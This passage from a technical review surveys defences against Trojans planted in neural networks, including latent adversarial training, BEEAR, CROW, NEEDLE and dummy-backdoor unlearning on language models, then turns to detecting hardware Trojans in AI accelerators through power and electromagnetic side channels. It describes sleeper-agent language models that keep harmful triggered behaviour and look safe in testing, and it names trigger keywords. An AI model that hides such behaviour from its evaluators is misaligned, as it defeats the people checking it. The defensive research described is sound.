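1. The program runs the examples through $f$ and keeps the hidden activations.
2. As PGD does with pixels, it moves the activations slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
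3. If the total change has become longer than $\epsilon$, the program shrinks it. With a budget of 2, a change of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6).
4. It clips the altered activations to the range that the unaltered ones covered in that batch.
5. After several rounds of this search, it runs the altered activations through $g$ and adjusts the weights so that the correct answer wins anyway.

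The search involves only the layers after the split, so each round takes less computation than a search over pixels.

Casper and colleagues wanted to remove model Trojans without knowing the trigger, and they state that they are not defending against an attacker with access to the hidden layers. If the trigger is a yellow sticker, it is hard to find among all possible pictures, but the network may contain a compact signal meaning "sticker present", which a program might turn on directly. Many of the hidden states that the search visits could never arise from a real input, a drawback they accept because the search is easier. Covering such states is an advantage against a hardware Trojan, because a circuit can produce them too, but they did not test the method on a hardware Trojan.

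### An advantage that depended on the data

In their image experiment, Casper and colleagues planted eight Trojans in an ImageNet classifier. Four used a 64-by-64-pixel patch as the trigger, and four used a feature that already occurred in some photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on clean pictures with latent training, ordinary adversarial training or random disturbances of the hidden activations.

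Any of these methods can trade clean accuracy for resistance to the Trojan, so the team ran each with several budgets and measured the area under the curve of the best combinations of the two. For patch triggers, latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The difference was 1.5% for natural features and 1.0% for a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries.

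The results were less consistent for Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues planted eight Trojans, each a keyword followed by a nonsensical string, using 25 poisoned examples per Trojan. They did this once in a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic and once in the BeaverTails dataset. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 clean examples. Latent training removed the Trojans better on the Anthropic data, while ordinary adversarial training, which here altered the numerical representations of the words, did better on BeaverTails. The Trojans were the same in both experiments, so the surrounding text probably caused the difference.

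All three methods, including the random disturbances, entrenched the Trojan with some settings. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this, and might also struggle to choose which layer to disturb. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept those that gave high clean and robust performance. They found latent training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and harder to configure.

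### Knowing the harm but not the trigger

Earlier the same year, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had described in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) a language model they built to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such planted behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in testing but kept the harmful behaviour. Adversarial training can correct only the failures it provokes, and a search over prompts may never find the trigger.

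Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried to provoke the failure from inside. Casper and colleagues' search had raised the loss in whatever way it could. Sheshadri and colleagues gave theirs a target. For a prompt $x$ with a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$, the adversary solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\; \tilde{y}\big)$$

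which makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model prefers $y$ despite the disturbance. The program altered activations in four layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt, so it did not interfere directly with the answer.

The team tested this on five language models in which other researchers had planted Trojans. Each model gave helpful, harmless answers until a secret keyword appeared, and then helped with harmful requests. The defender did not know the keyword and had no examples of triggered answers, but knew roughly what kind of harm to expect and had a separate collection of harmful text to represent it.

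As a baseline, Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. They ran it for 1,024 steps with and without the latent adversary. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows four of the five models.

| Trigger | Score with trigger, no repair | After DPO | After DPO with latent training | Same model, no trigger |
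|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the Trojan. Latent training helped in every case and lowered scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. When the defender also had approximate triggers reconstructed by a red team, the four scores with the trigger rose further, to between 0.69 and 3.75.

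Sheshadri and colleagues call the method a solution to the "Sleeper Agent" problem, a claim that goes further than their results. They did not test it on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In every row of the table, the repaired model's answers were still less safe with the trigger than without it, and for "ILoveAppleJuice" the gap was almost four points. The method also needs examples of the kind of harm the Trojan causes, so a defender who trains against dangerous instructions has no particular reason to expect this to remove a Trojan that inserts flaws into code.

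### Results on newer language models

Results from 2026 are less favourable to this family of defences. Several recent comparisons include two of them, BEEAR and CROW. BEEAR (2024) searches for a change to the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) that brings out unwanted answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite that change. It closely resembles Sheshadri and colleagues' method. CROW (2025) fine-tunes a model so that its activations point in similar directions from one layer to the next, on the assumption that a Trojan disrupts this consistency.

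*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu et al., 2026) tested BEEAR and CROW on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three datasets and three types of trigger. When the attacker had changed the labels of the poisoned examples, BEEAR lowered the average attack success rate to 17.3% and CROW lowered it to 15.6%. Against clean-label Trojans, the success rate stayed around 90% with either method. With a third defence, RepGuard, the success rate was 30.6% for clean-label Trojans but 91.7% for those with changed labels.

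Adversarial training on pictures also had trouble with clean-label Trojans, and Zeng and colleagues offer an explanation for language models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In Gemma-2-9B, they picked the 60 features that contributed most to each Trojan. One had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model saw the trigger, and at most 0.5 when either the poisoning or the trigger was missing. Between 27 and 35 of the 60 features behaved like this in Trojans with false labels, but only 10 to 16 did in clean-label Trojans. Clean-label Trojans relied more on features that the model also uses for ordinary text, which are harder to suppress without side effects.

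The effectiveness of these defences also depends on the model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six Trojans each in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. On average, CROW reduced the attack success rate in Gemma from 99.5% to 5.0%, but the model lost 14.8% of its performance on standard tests and gave harmful answers about 20 percentage points more often. In Qwen, the attack success rate was still 63.3% after CROW. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that BEEAR's effect varies between model families. BEEAR was also much weaker against EmbedX, a Trojan designed with constraints on how it changes the embeddings.

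Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly. It compares activations with and without the trigger to find a direction $b$ that represents the Trojan, then removes that direction from what the layers write. In its simplest form, the edit replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W - b\,(b^{\top}W)$$

where $b$ has length 1. This simple edit also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the Trojan's direction overlaps with the directions that produce refusals. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions while removing $b$. The average attack success rate fell to 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen, with less than 1% lost on standard tests. The defender has to know the trigger, so NEEDLE can only follow a successful search for it. The result does support the idea behind latent training, since a Trojan that lies largely along one direction is something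 that a search over hidden activations could plausibly find.

Several groups have tried to work around not knowing the attacker's trigger by planting a second Trojan themselves. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) add a Trojan with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. They found that two Trojans with the same purpose shift the activations in similar directions, even when their triggers differ, so removing the dummy also weakens the unknown Trojan. In the middle and later layers, the similarity (where 1 means identical directions) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. As with Sheshadri and colleagues' method, the defender needs to know what the attacker is trying to achieve.

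Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, show that removing one Trojan can suppress others, depending on what the Trojans do. They planted up to eight Trojans in each of six models and removed one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the Trojan that switched the output to German also suppressed the one for French, as did removing either of the two that changed capitalisation. Trojans that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. Training on clean text alone had no such effect, so simple forgetting doesn't explain the suppression.

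*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments on language-model agents. Planting a second Trojan erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning the second one removed almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four Trojans, planting erased only about 36%. Unlearning one of them then removed 52 of the 60 others.

Planting and removing a dummy now looks at least as promising as latent training for defending an open model of this size, provided the dummy's purpose resembles the attacker's. Neither Zeng's nor Kim's group tested Sheshadri and colleagues' exact method, which may do better than BEEAR. The models tested had at most 12 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the much larger systems that most people use.

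### Training against altered weights

Adversarial weight perturbation adds a second search to adversarial training on images. After finding the worst pixel changes, the program looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss further. The change to each layer is limited in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. The program calculates the weight update at this worst point and applies it to the original weights. The resulting network sits in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Researchers usually use the method to make resistance to altered images carry over to new images, so success at that task is weak evidence that it defends against Trojans.

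Adversarial neuron pruning turns a similar search into a repair. The defender has a suspect model and a small set of clean pictures. The program strengthens or weakens each neuron slightly, choosing the changes that cause the most errors. In a model with a Trojan, these errors tend to favour the attacker's label, because some neurons already push towards it. To find those neurons, the program gives each neuron $j$ a mask $m_j$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its incoming weights, and solves

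$$\min_{m} \;\; a\,L(m) \;+\; (1-a)\,\max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} L(m+\delta)$$

Here $L(m)$ is the average loss on the clean pictures with the masks in place, and $a$ balances ordinary accuracy against the worst case. Useful neurons keep a mask near 1, and the program deletes neurons whose masks fall close to 0.

This method removes neurons that become dangerous after a small perturbation, whereas ordinary pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. This method should be less effective against a Trojan like Grond, which spreads its effect over many neurons.

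### Bit errors in an accelerator

Accelerator designers also want networks that tolerate altered weights, because lowering the supply voltage of a chip's memory saves energy but flips some of the stored bits. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to withstand both these accidental flips and flips that an attacker chooses.

Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has about 5.5 million 8-bit weights, or 44 million bits. Flipping the highest bit of a weight shifts it by half its possible range, while flipping the lowest barely changes it. Each training step calculates the loss once with the intact weights and once with randomly flipped bits, then uses both results to adjust the intact weights. Stutz and colleagues also capped every weight at a small value. The network can then reach a confident answer only by combining many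 weights, so errors in a few of them matter less.

At an error rate of 1%, about 440,000 bits are wrong. A network with carefully designed rounding but no other protection misclassified 32.05% of test pictures at this rate, compared with 4.32% without bit errors. Limiting the weights in each layer reduced the misclassification rate to 7.04%, and adding random bit errors during training reduced it to 6.36%. Without bit errors, the protected network misclassified 4.62% of pictures, so the protection reduced accuracy only slightly. Designers could use this tolerance to save about 20% of the memory's energy while losing less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

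The random flips have to vary during training. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of flips covering 2.5% of the bits, its error rate was 7.41% on that pattern but 61.59% on random patterns that flipped bits at the same rate. A network trained only for a defender's guess about where a chip will fail could therefore perform badly if the guess is wrong.

An attacker who knows the network and picks which bits to flip needs far fewer flips. In the next table, the attacker flips at most one bit per weight, and the figures are the highest test errors that Stutz and colleagues caused in 80 differently configured attempts.

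| CIFAR-10 network | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rounding only | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Limited weights | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 83.93% |
| Limited weights, random errors in training | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 80.36% |
| Limited weights, worst-case errors in training | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 77.43% |

Training on worst-case flips was not clearly better than training on random ones. This is surprising because training on random noise in images gives little protection against adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues point out that their random training used a very large number of flips, about 880,000 for the network in the table. Worst-case training was also hard to tune, and they couldn't make it work well with more than 160 flips on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, worst-case training had a much clearer advantage. With 240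 chosen flips, the error was 41.66% after worst-case training and 81.16% after random training.

These figures come from attacks meant to ruin the network's accuracy. An attacker who flips bits to install a Trojan would try to leave accuracy on ordinary pictures unchanged, so a low test error in this table doesn't show that the network would resist such an attack. The experiments are also five years old and use small image networks.

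Stutz and colleagues' most useful result for hardware Trojans comes from a smaller experiment in which they put random bit errors in different places. The table shows the test errors of the four networks, all of which had limited weights.

| Errors during training | No errors | 1% of weight bits | 0.5% of input bits | 0.5% of activation bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96% | 7.04% | 22.80% | 21.58% |
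| Weights | 4.62% | 6.36% | 22.40% | 19.83% |
| Activations | 5.43% | 7.96% | 21.90% | 10.16% |
| Weights, inputs and activations | 9.16% | 11.09% | 13.80% | 13.51% |

Training on weight errors barely helped with errors in the inputs or activations. Training on activation errors halved the damage from activation errors but made the network slightly worse at handling weight errors. Training on all three kinds of error lowered the error rate when inputs or activations were corrupted. However, the network made nearly twice as many mistakes when the hardware worked perfectly, and with flipped weight bits its error rate was 11.09%, against 7.04% for the network trained without any errors. This supports the suspicion that robustness in one place may not carry over to another. Stutz and colleagues tested only random errors, not an attacker who chooses which activations to corrupt, which is the case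 closest to Clements and Lao's Trojan.

### A circuit after the last layer

The final layer was a weak point even in the network trained on worst-case flips. With 320 flips, an attacker who targeted only that layer caused an error rate of 26.22%, compared with 12.33% when targeting only the first layer. In Clements and Lao's simulations, a hardware Trojan could always produce some wrong label by changing only one of the ten output neurons.

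Training can still make this harder if the Trojan adds a limited amount to a logit. If the logits are 4.1 for "stop sign" and 1.3 for "speed limit", the Trojan has to add more than 2.8 to the "speed limit" logit to change the prediction. Training that widens the gap increases the amount required.

Adversarial training does not help against a circuit that swaps two output scores, as in the Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues inserted through the FINN compiler. If training raised the "stop sign" score from 4.1 to 41, the circuit would give 41 to "speed limit". Training also does not help against a circuit that ignores the scores and outputs a fixed label. Both circuits act after the last trained layer, so weights that give the right answer on a clean chip cannot also give it on the altered one. Latent adversarial training, pruning and bit-error training therefore leave these Trojans as effective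 as before, and the defender has to look for them in the hardware.

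## Detecting hardware Trojans from power and other side channels

Suppose a company designs a clean accelerator chip for recognising road signs and receives a thousand copies from a foundry. Someone may have added a Trojan circuit during manufacture. Checking how the chips classify ordinary pictures will probably not reveal it, but a side-channel test can work without the trigger if the added circuit draws power, delays a signal or emits an electromagnetic field while inactive. The main obstacle is that these measurements also vary between clean chips, often by more than the effect of a small Trojan.

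### From test pictures to a verdict

The tester first chooses the input images. Every chip must run the same model on the same images in the same order, starting from the same internal state, because power draw depends on the numbers the chip is processing. Some images should cause little activity in the legitimate circuit, so that a constantly running trigger detector accounts for a larger share of the total power. A blank image, for example, may produce many zeros in the hidden layers, so fewer wires switch. Other images should exercise every part of the chip, since a Trojan may respond only to activity near it.

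To record a power trace, the tester puts a small resistor in the supply line. The voltage across the resistor is proportional to the current, and an oscilloscope samples it at very short intervals. Temperature and supply voltage have to stay constant because both affect the power.

The traces never start at exactly the same moment, so a program shifts each one by a few samples until it best matches the others. Without this alignment, averaging would blur sharp peaks and hide small differences. The program then averages the $N$ traces recorded for the same picture. Random measurement errors partly cancel, which reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so averaging 100 traces leaves a tenth of the original noise.

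Next, the program subtracts a reference trace, ideally an average from several golden chips. A Trojan might appear as a small bump wherever its trigger detector is active. The tester measures how much clean chips differ from one another and sets the threshold for a suspicious bump above that variation.

Long traces make false alarms more likely. If the tester checks 2,500 samples and flags any that lie more than two standard deviations above the clean average, a clean chip will exceed the threshold at about 57 of them by chance. The tester therefore needs a much higher threshold for single samples, or a way to condense the whole trace into one number. Unusually low readings can also be a sign of a Trojan, since most of the Trojans that Ahmed and colleagues inserted through the FINN compiler lowered the chip's total power.

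### Why more traces stop helping

Take one stretch of the trace, in which the average clean chip draws power $\mu$. For a particular chip, the average of $N$ traces is

$$M = \mu + d + p + \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{N}$$

where $d$ is the power that a Trojan adds (zero in a clean chip), $p$ is the chip's own deviation due to process variation, and $m_j$ is the error in the $j$-th measurement. The errors are new each time, but $p$ is the same in every trace of that chip.

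Let $s_p$ be the standard deviation of $p$ across clean chips and $s_m$ that of a single measurement error. The variances of independent errors add up, and averaging $N$ errors divides their variance by $N$. The readings of clean chips therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s_p^2 + s_m^2/N}$. Dividing the Trojan's added power by this gives the detection score:

$$z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{s_p^2 + s_m^2/N}}$$

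In an invented example, a Trojan adds 1 milliwatt, with $s_p = 0.5$ mW and $s_m = 1$ mW. With 100 traces, the score is $1/\sqrt{0.25 + 0.01}$, or 1.96. The last column of the table assumes bell-shaped errors and a threshold that 5% of clean chips exceed.

| Traces | Noise left in the average | Score $z$ | Trojan chips caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 mW | 0.89 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.32 mW | 1.69 | 52% |
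| 100 | 0.10 mW | 1.96 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 mW | 2.00 | 64% |

Averaging 10,000 traces instead of 100 takes a hundred times as long and catches two more Trojan chips in every hundred. More traces cannot raise the score above $d/s_p$, which is 2 here, because averaging leaves both the Trojan's contribution and the chip's own deviation unchanged. To catch 99% of Trojan chips while flagging only 1% of clean ones, the tester would need a score of about 4.65. That would require a Trojan that adds at least 2.33 mW, or a measurement that varies less between clean chips.

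The formula also assumes that the tester knows $\mu$ exactly. If the reference is a single golden chip measured in the same way, that chip's own deviation from $\mu$ doubles the variance and lowers the highest possible score from 2 to 1.41. Averaging $K$ golden chips makes the variance $1 + 1/K$ times the original, so with ten chips the score is only about 5% lower than if $\mu$ were known exactly.

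Measuring more suspect chips can help even when taking more traces doesn't. If every chip in the delivery contains the Trojan, averaging nine chips divides $s_p$ by three and raises the limit to 6, given a good enough reference. In practice the gain is smaller, because chips from one production run tend to deviate in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shared deviation.

The example favours the defender. The spiking-network Trojan built by Raptis and colleagues also added 1 mW, but to a chip drawing 3.516 watts. If the power drawn by clean copies of that chip varied by 1%, $s_p$ would be about 35 mW and the score at most 0.03. In a region that draws only 50 mW, however, 1% is 0.5 mW, and the same Trojan would reach a score of 2. Much of the work on side channels is an attempt to raise the score by measuring a smaller part of the chip or a quantity that varies less.

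### Which signals reveal a dormant circuit

A dormant Trojan draws power when its trigger detector switches. It also leaks power, equal to the leakage current times the supply voltage. Leakage used to be a small part of the total, but Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025) note in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* that smaller transistors leak more and that leakage now rivals switching power in many kinds of device.

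To measure leakage alone, the tester stops the clock, waits for the switching to end and records the remaining current. This can reveal circuits that no test input activates. But leakage depends strongly on temperature and varies widely between clean chips, so $s_p$ is large.

Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026), in *PATCH-FFT*, describe three ways researchers have tried to deal with this. The first estimates the leakage of individual gates by solving a system of constraints built from the design. It worked well in simulation, but realistic process variation makes the solution unstable. The second measures the current at several supply pins at once, because a Trojan near one pin should raise the reading there more than elsewhere. The third spreads voltage sensors across the chip, which researchers have tried on 24 FPGA boards. Extra probes or built-in sensors make these tests harder to apply to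 a chip already on the market.

Timing can also reveal a Trojan, because a Trojan has to connect to the wires it watches or changes, and each connection delays the signal slightly. The tester can measure a path's delay by raising the clock frequency in small steps until the path's output arrives too late and the chip makes an error. The Trojan can be dormant during this test, but the tester has to exercise the path it touches. Checking the chip's top speed is not enough, because that depends only on the slowest path. The altered accelerator of Warnecke and colleagues ran no slower than the original, but the Trojan may still have delayed a faster path.

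An electromagnetic probe is a small coil held just above the chip. It mainly picks up the currents beneath it, so the rest of the chip adds less background. Its readings depend on its position, so a tester who positions it slightly differently over two chips may mistake the resulting difference for a sign of a Trojan.

Heat is the least promising signal for a dormant circuit because it spreads sideways through the silicon and changes slowly. On a chip that warms by 10 °C for each watt, an extra milliwatt raises the temperature by 0.01 °C. Forte, Bao and Srivastava use the temperature sensors that many chips already contain, but they look for the change that occurs when a Trojan activates while the chip is in use.

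| Signal | What a dormant Trojan contributes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Switching power | Activity of the trigger detector | The rest of the chip switches far more |
| Leakage current | Current through every added transistor | Large differences between clean chips |
| Timing | Delay on the wires it connects to | The test must exercise those wires |
| Electromagnetic emission | A local field from the trigger detector | Placing the probe identically each time |
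| Heat | Very little until the payload runs | Slow and blurred readings |

Raptis and colleagues list other non-destructive ways to detect their Trojan, including optical analysis, laser probing and measuring how the chip reflects a radio signal. A golden chip is preferable for these methods but not essential.

### Fingerprinting a family of chips

Side-channel testing for Trojans goes back to *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed that a tester measure the side channels of a few chips from a batch, then take those chips apart to confirm that they match the design. This destroys the chips, but their measurements serve as a fingerprint of the clean design. The tester can then compare the remaining chips with the fingerprint without damaging them.

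Comparing total power was inadequate because process variation masked the Trojans. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used the fact that clean chips vary more in some respects than in others. A chip with slightly faster transistors may draw more current throughout long stretches of the trace, so thousands of samples rise and fall together. The Karhunen–Loève expansion, a statistical technique, finds these shared patterns. Removing them leaves clean chips looking nearly alike, and a Trojan may stand out if its contribution has a different shape. In terms of the detection score, this means finding a combination of samples that makes $s_p$ small while keeping much of $d$.

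In simulations of encryption circuits, Agrawal and colleagues detected Trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth the size of the main circuit. The spiking-network Trojan, which enlarged its chip by 0.14%, would fall just above this range. But the researchers used simulated power and modelled the process variation themselves. They also warned that finding even smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design, and large AI accelerators now have tens of billions of transistors.

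The method also needs at least a few clean chips, so it cannot find a Trojan that came with a bought-in design.

### Substitutes for a golden chip

A tester who has a clean design but no trusted chip can simulate the power that the design should draw. Sanjaya and colleagues explain that such predictions are less accurate than measurements because they often leave out process variation, voltage drops along the supply lines and stray electrical effects in the wiring. A 1% prediction error would hide most of the accelerator Trojans described so far, and averaging would not remove the error.

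A program can learn to correct some of the error. *LASCA*, by Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, does this for timing by training a neural network to relate the delays predicted at the design stage to those measured on the chip. A Trojan touches only a few of the chip's many paths, so it should have little effect on what the network learns, and the affected paths then look slower than expected. The method found close to 90% of the Trojans, although again in simulation.

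Another option is to compare two regions of the same chip that contain the same circuit and do the same work. Process variation affects neighbouring regions in similar ways, so much of it cancels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the regions' deviations, and only one region has the Trojan, the score becomes

$$z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)\,s_p^2 + 2\,s_m^2/N}}$$

With the same invented values and a correlation of 0.9, 100 traces give a score of 3.78 and 10,000 give 4.46. The comparison with a perfectly known reference never scored above 2. Extra traces are worth taking here because measurement noise is a larger share of the remaining variation. If the correlation is below 0.5, the second region adds more variation than it cancels, so comparing the two regions makes detection harder.

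Accelerators are unusually well suited to this test because many consist of a grid of identical arithmetic units. The tester can choose weights and inputs so that every unit multiplies the same numbers. The test can't detect a Trojan that is present in every unit, or one in a part of the chip that has no duplicate, such as the circuit that compares the final scores.

The tester can also run the same picture through one chip several times and look for changes in the measurements. Comparing these runs cancels the chip's fixed deviation $p$, but it also cancels any constant contribution from the Trojan. The test can therefore help detect a Trojan whose internal state changes, such as one that counts classifications, but it misses a trigger detector that does the same thing on every run. Warming during the test can also cause gradual changes unrelated to a Trojan.

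Two recent methods look for structure in a single chip's electromagnetic emissions. In one, *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) split a recording into short windows and measure which frequencies are present in each. They repeat this with several window lengths and describe each result as a mixture of bell curves. The mixture fluctuates in Trojan-free circuits, and the method looks for circuits that depart from this pattern. It targets Trojans that run all the time, which helps testers who have no way to activate a Trojan.

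A month later, the same researchers studied Trojans that stay dormant until triggered. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) report clear separation between Trojan-free and activated conditions for four Trojans in an encryption circuit. The method needs no golden chip or labelled examples, but it only works if the Trojan activates during the measurements.

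Testers can also compare the chips in a delivery with one another. A program can learn the range of normal readings from all of them and flag the outliers. This could reveal Trojans if the foundry altered only a few of the chips, but if it altered all of them, the Trojan's effect on the readings becomes part of the normal range.

### Detectors that learn from power traces

Most recent detectors replace the hand-made comparison with a trained model. Many use the same public collection of power traces, recorded from FPGA boards running AES, a standard encryption algorithm, with Trojans from the TrustHub benchmark library. These Trojans mostly leak the secret key. The collection has about 10,000 traces per condition, each with 2,500 samples.

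Senevirathne and Rezaei's *PATCH-FFT* computes each trace's signal strength at 1,251 frequencies. A circuit that repeats an action at a steady rate produces peaks at certain frequencies, even when the repetition is hard to see in the original trace. The program divides the frequencies into 79 groups, and a transformer learns which combinations of groups indicate a Trojan. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate model for each of eight Trojans. On average, the models classified 89.56% of single traces correctly when the Trojan was dormant and 92.31% when it was active, compared with about 50% for guessing.

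| How the Trojan leaks the key | Trojans | Accuracy, dormant | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in switching power | 3 | 95.5–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Radio signal | 3 | 82.8–89.2% | 84.3–92.4% |
| Changes in leakage current | 2 | 77.3–88.4% | 83.6–92.1% |

The easiest Trojans to find contained counters and code generators that ran on the encryption circuit's clock while the payload was inactive. An accelerator Trojan that counts classifications updates its count only once per picture, so its peaks would probably be much weaker.

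It is also somewhat unclear what the dormant figures measure. Senevirathne and Rezaei use "disabled" to mean a dormant Trojan when they describe the recordings, but the Trojan-free class when they describe the classifier. If the supposedly clean traces came from a circuit containing a disabled Trojan, the model did not learn to distinguish chips with a Trojan from chips without one, which is what a chip buyer needs.

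*Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026), another July 2026 paper from the same laboratory, aims to detect Trojans before they activate. It trains a network on clean traces to predict the next power reading from the previous 50. The network treats the readings as points on a continuous curve, so it can handle samples taken at uneven intervals. Its predictions should be less accurate when the circuit contains a Trojan. The program averages the squared errors over the whole trace and compares the result with two thresholds. The lower one separates clean circuits from those with dormant Trojans, and the higher one separates dormant Trojans from active ones. Setting the lower threshold requires some labelled traces from both clean and Trojan circuits.

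The public recordings do not show when each Trojan activated, so Senevirathne and colleagues could not set the second threshold from them. To test sensitivity, they added random noise to clean traces as a stand-in for a dormant Trojan:

| Added noise, as a share of peak power | Accuracy on simulated dormant Trojans |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55.7% |
| 2% | 62.5% |
| 3% | 80.2% |
| 4% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 92.2% |

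They conclude that Trojans may escape detection if they change the power by less than 3% of its peak. The spiking-network Trojan raised average power by 0.028%, about a hundredth of that threshold. Peak and average power are different measures, but the gap is too large for the difference to matter much. One of the divided Trojans in *HAMLOCK* raised a small accelerator's power by 3.4%, so it might just be detectable.

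A tester might still find a Trojan well below 3% by averaging many traces. Averaging removes random noise, which differs from trace to trace, but preserves the signal of a Trojan that does the same thing for the same input. The 3% figure is therefore not necessarily a physical limit. The experiment shows how this detector handles added noise, but provides little evidence about real dormant circuits.

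Other detectors learn only from clean traces. Sarker and Dofe's *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis* trains a network to compress and reconstruct such traces. The network reconstructs unfamiliar traces badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests a Trojan. The detector classified 84.3% of 40,000 traces correctly, half of them from circuits with a Trojan. The Trojan was a loop of 11 elements that oscillates once an internal signal turns it on, which makes it much noisier than a dormant circuit.

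Puspa, Enan and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Enabled Side Channel Power Analysis Based Hardware Trojan Detection Method*, combine features of the original traces with features of their frequencies, and report higher accuracy than earlier methods on twelve Trojans. *Robust hardware trojan detection leveraging dual domain features* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.987 for several models combined on AES Trojans. It describes the method as golden-chip-free because the detector does not compare a suspect chip with a trusted one. That term can mislead buyers. *PATCH-FFT* also needs only one trace from the suspect chip to classify it, but it first had to be trained on traces already labelled as clean or Trojan.

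### One board is not a population

According to Senevirathne and Rezaei, the traces for each Trojan came from a single FPGA. Senevirathne and colleagues write that the same collection covers two boards. With one board, $s_p$ is zero and the detection score reduces to

$$z = \frac{d\sqrt{N}}{s_m}$$

which grows without limit as the tester adds traces. The hardest part of testing a delivery of chips is then missing from the experiment. Two boards would improve matters only slightly, since nobody can estimate the spread of a population reliably from two members.

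Senevirathne and Rezaei tried to make up for this by scaling each test trace by a random factor and adding slowly varying noise. Average accuracy on dormant Trojans fell from 89.56% to 88.71% at 5% variation, and to 80.42% at 20%. Almost all the loss came from the added noise, because the program standardises every trace and so removes differences in overall scale. This is useful, but real process variation also changes the balance between regions of a chip, and it stays the same each time a tester measures that chip. Artificial changes to one board's recordings may not reproduce either effect.

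Evidence from microprocessors is somewhat more encouraging. *MacLeR* (2020) compares the current drawn by individual instructions and finds that Trojans changed these profiles much more than process variation did. Process variation alone lowered the detector's accuracy by less than 1% on average, but combining it with worst-case ageing lowered accuracy by 9%. A reference taken from new chips may therefore become unreliable for chips that have been in a car for years.

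FPGA experiments can also make Trojans look easier to find than they are, because a trained detector might recognise the way the design software rearranged the circuit around the Trojan. An attacker at a foundry who adds a few gates to an existing layout would leave most of the circuit in place, so the detector would lose that clue.

### From encryption circuits to accelerators

Almost all the results above for learned detectors come from AES and a small serial-communication circuit. AES-128 performs the same ten rounds on 16 bytes in every encryption, so its traces have a regular shape. An accelerator may carry out millions of multiplications for one picture, and the power each one uses depends on the numbers involved. A common way to approximate this power is to count the bits that change. Replacing 10110010 with 11011001 in a register flips five bits, while writing the same number again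 flips none. Two pictures can therefore give quite different traces on the same clean chip, especially if one produces many zeros after ReLU.

Variation between pictures is less of a problem on a test bench, where the tester can show every chip the same pictures so that most of the variation cancels. It remains a problem for a detector that has to judge whatever pictures a car sees. Fixed test pictures may also leave the Trojan's own detector almost inactive if it responds only to unusual activations.

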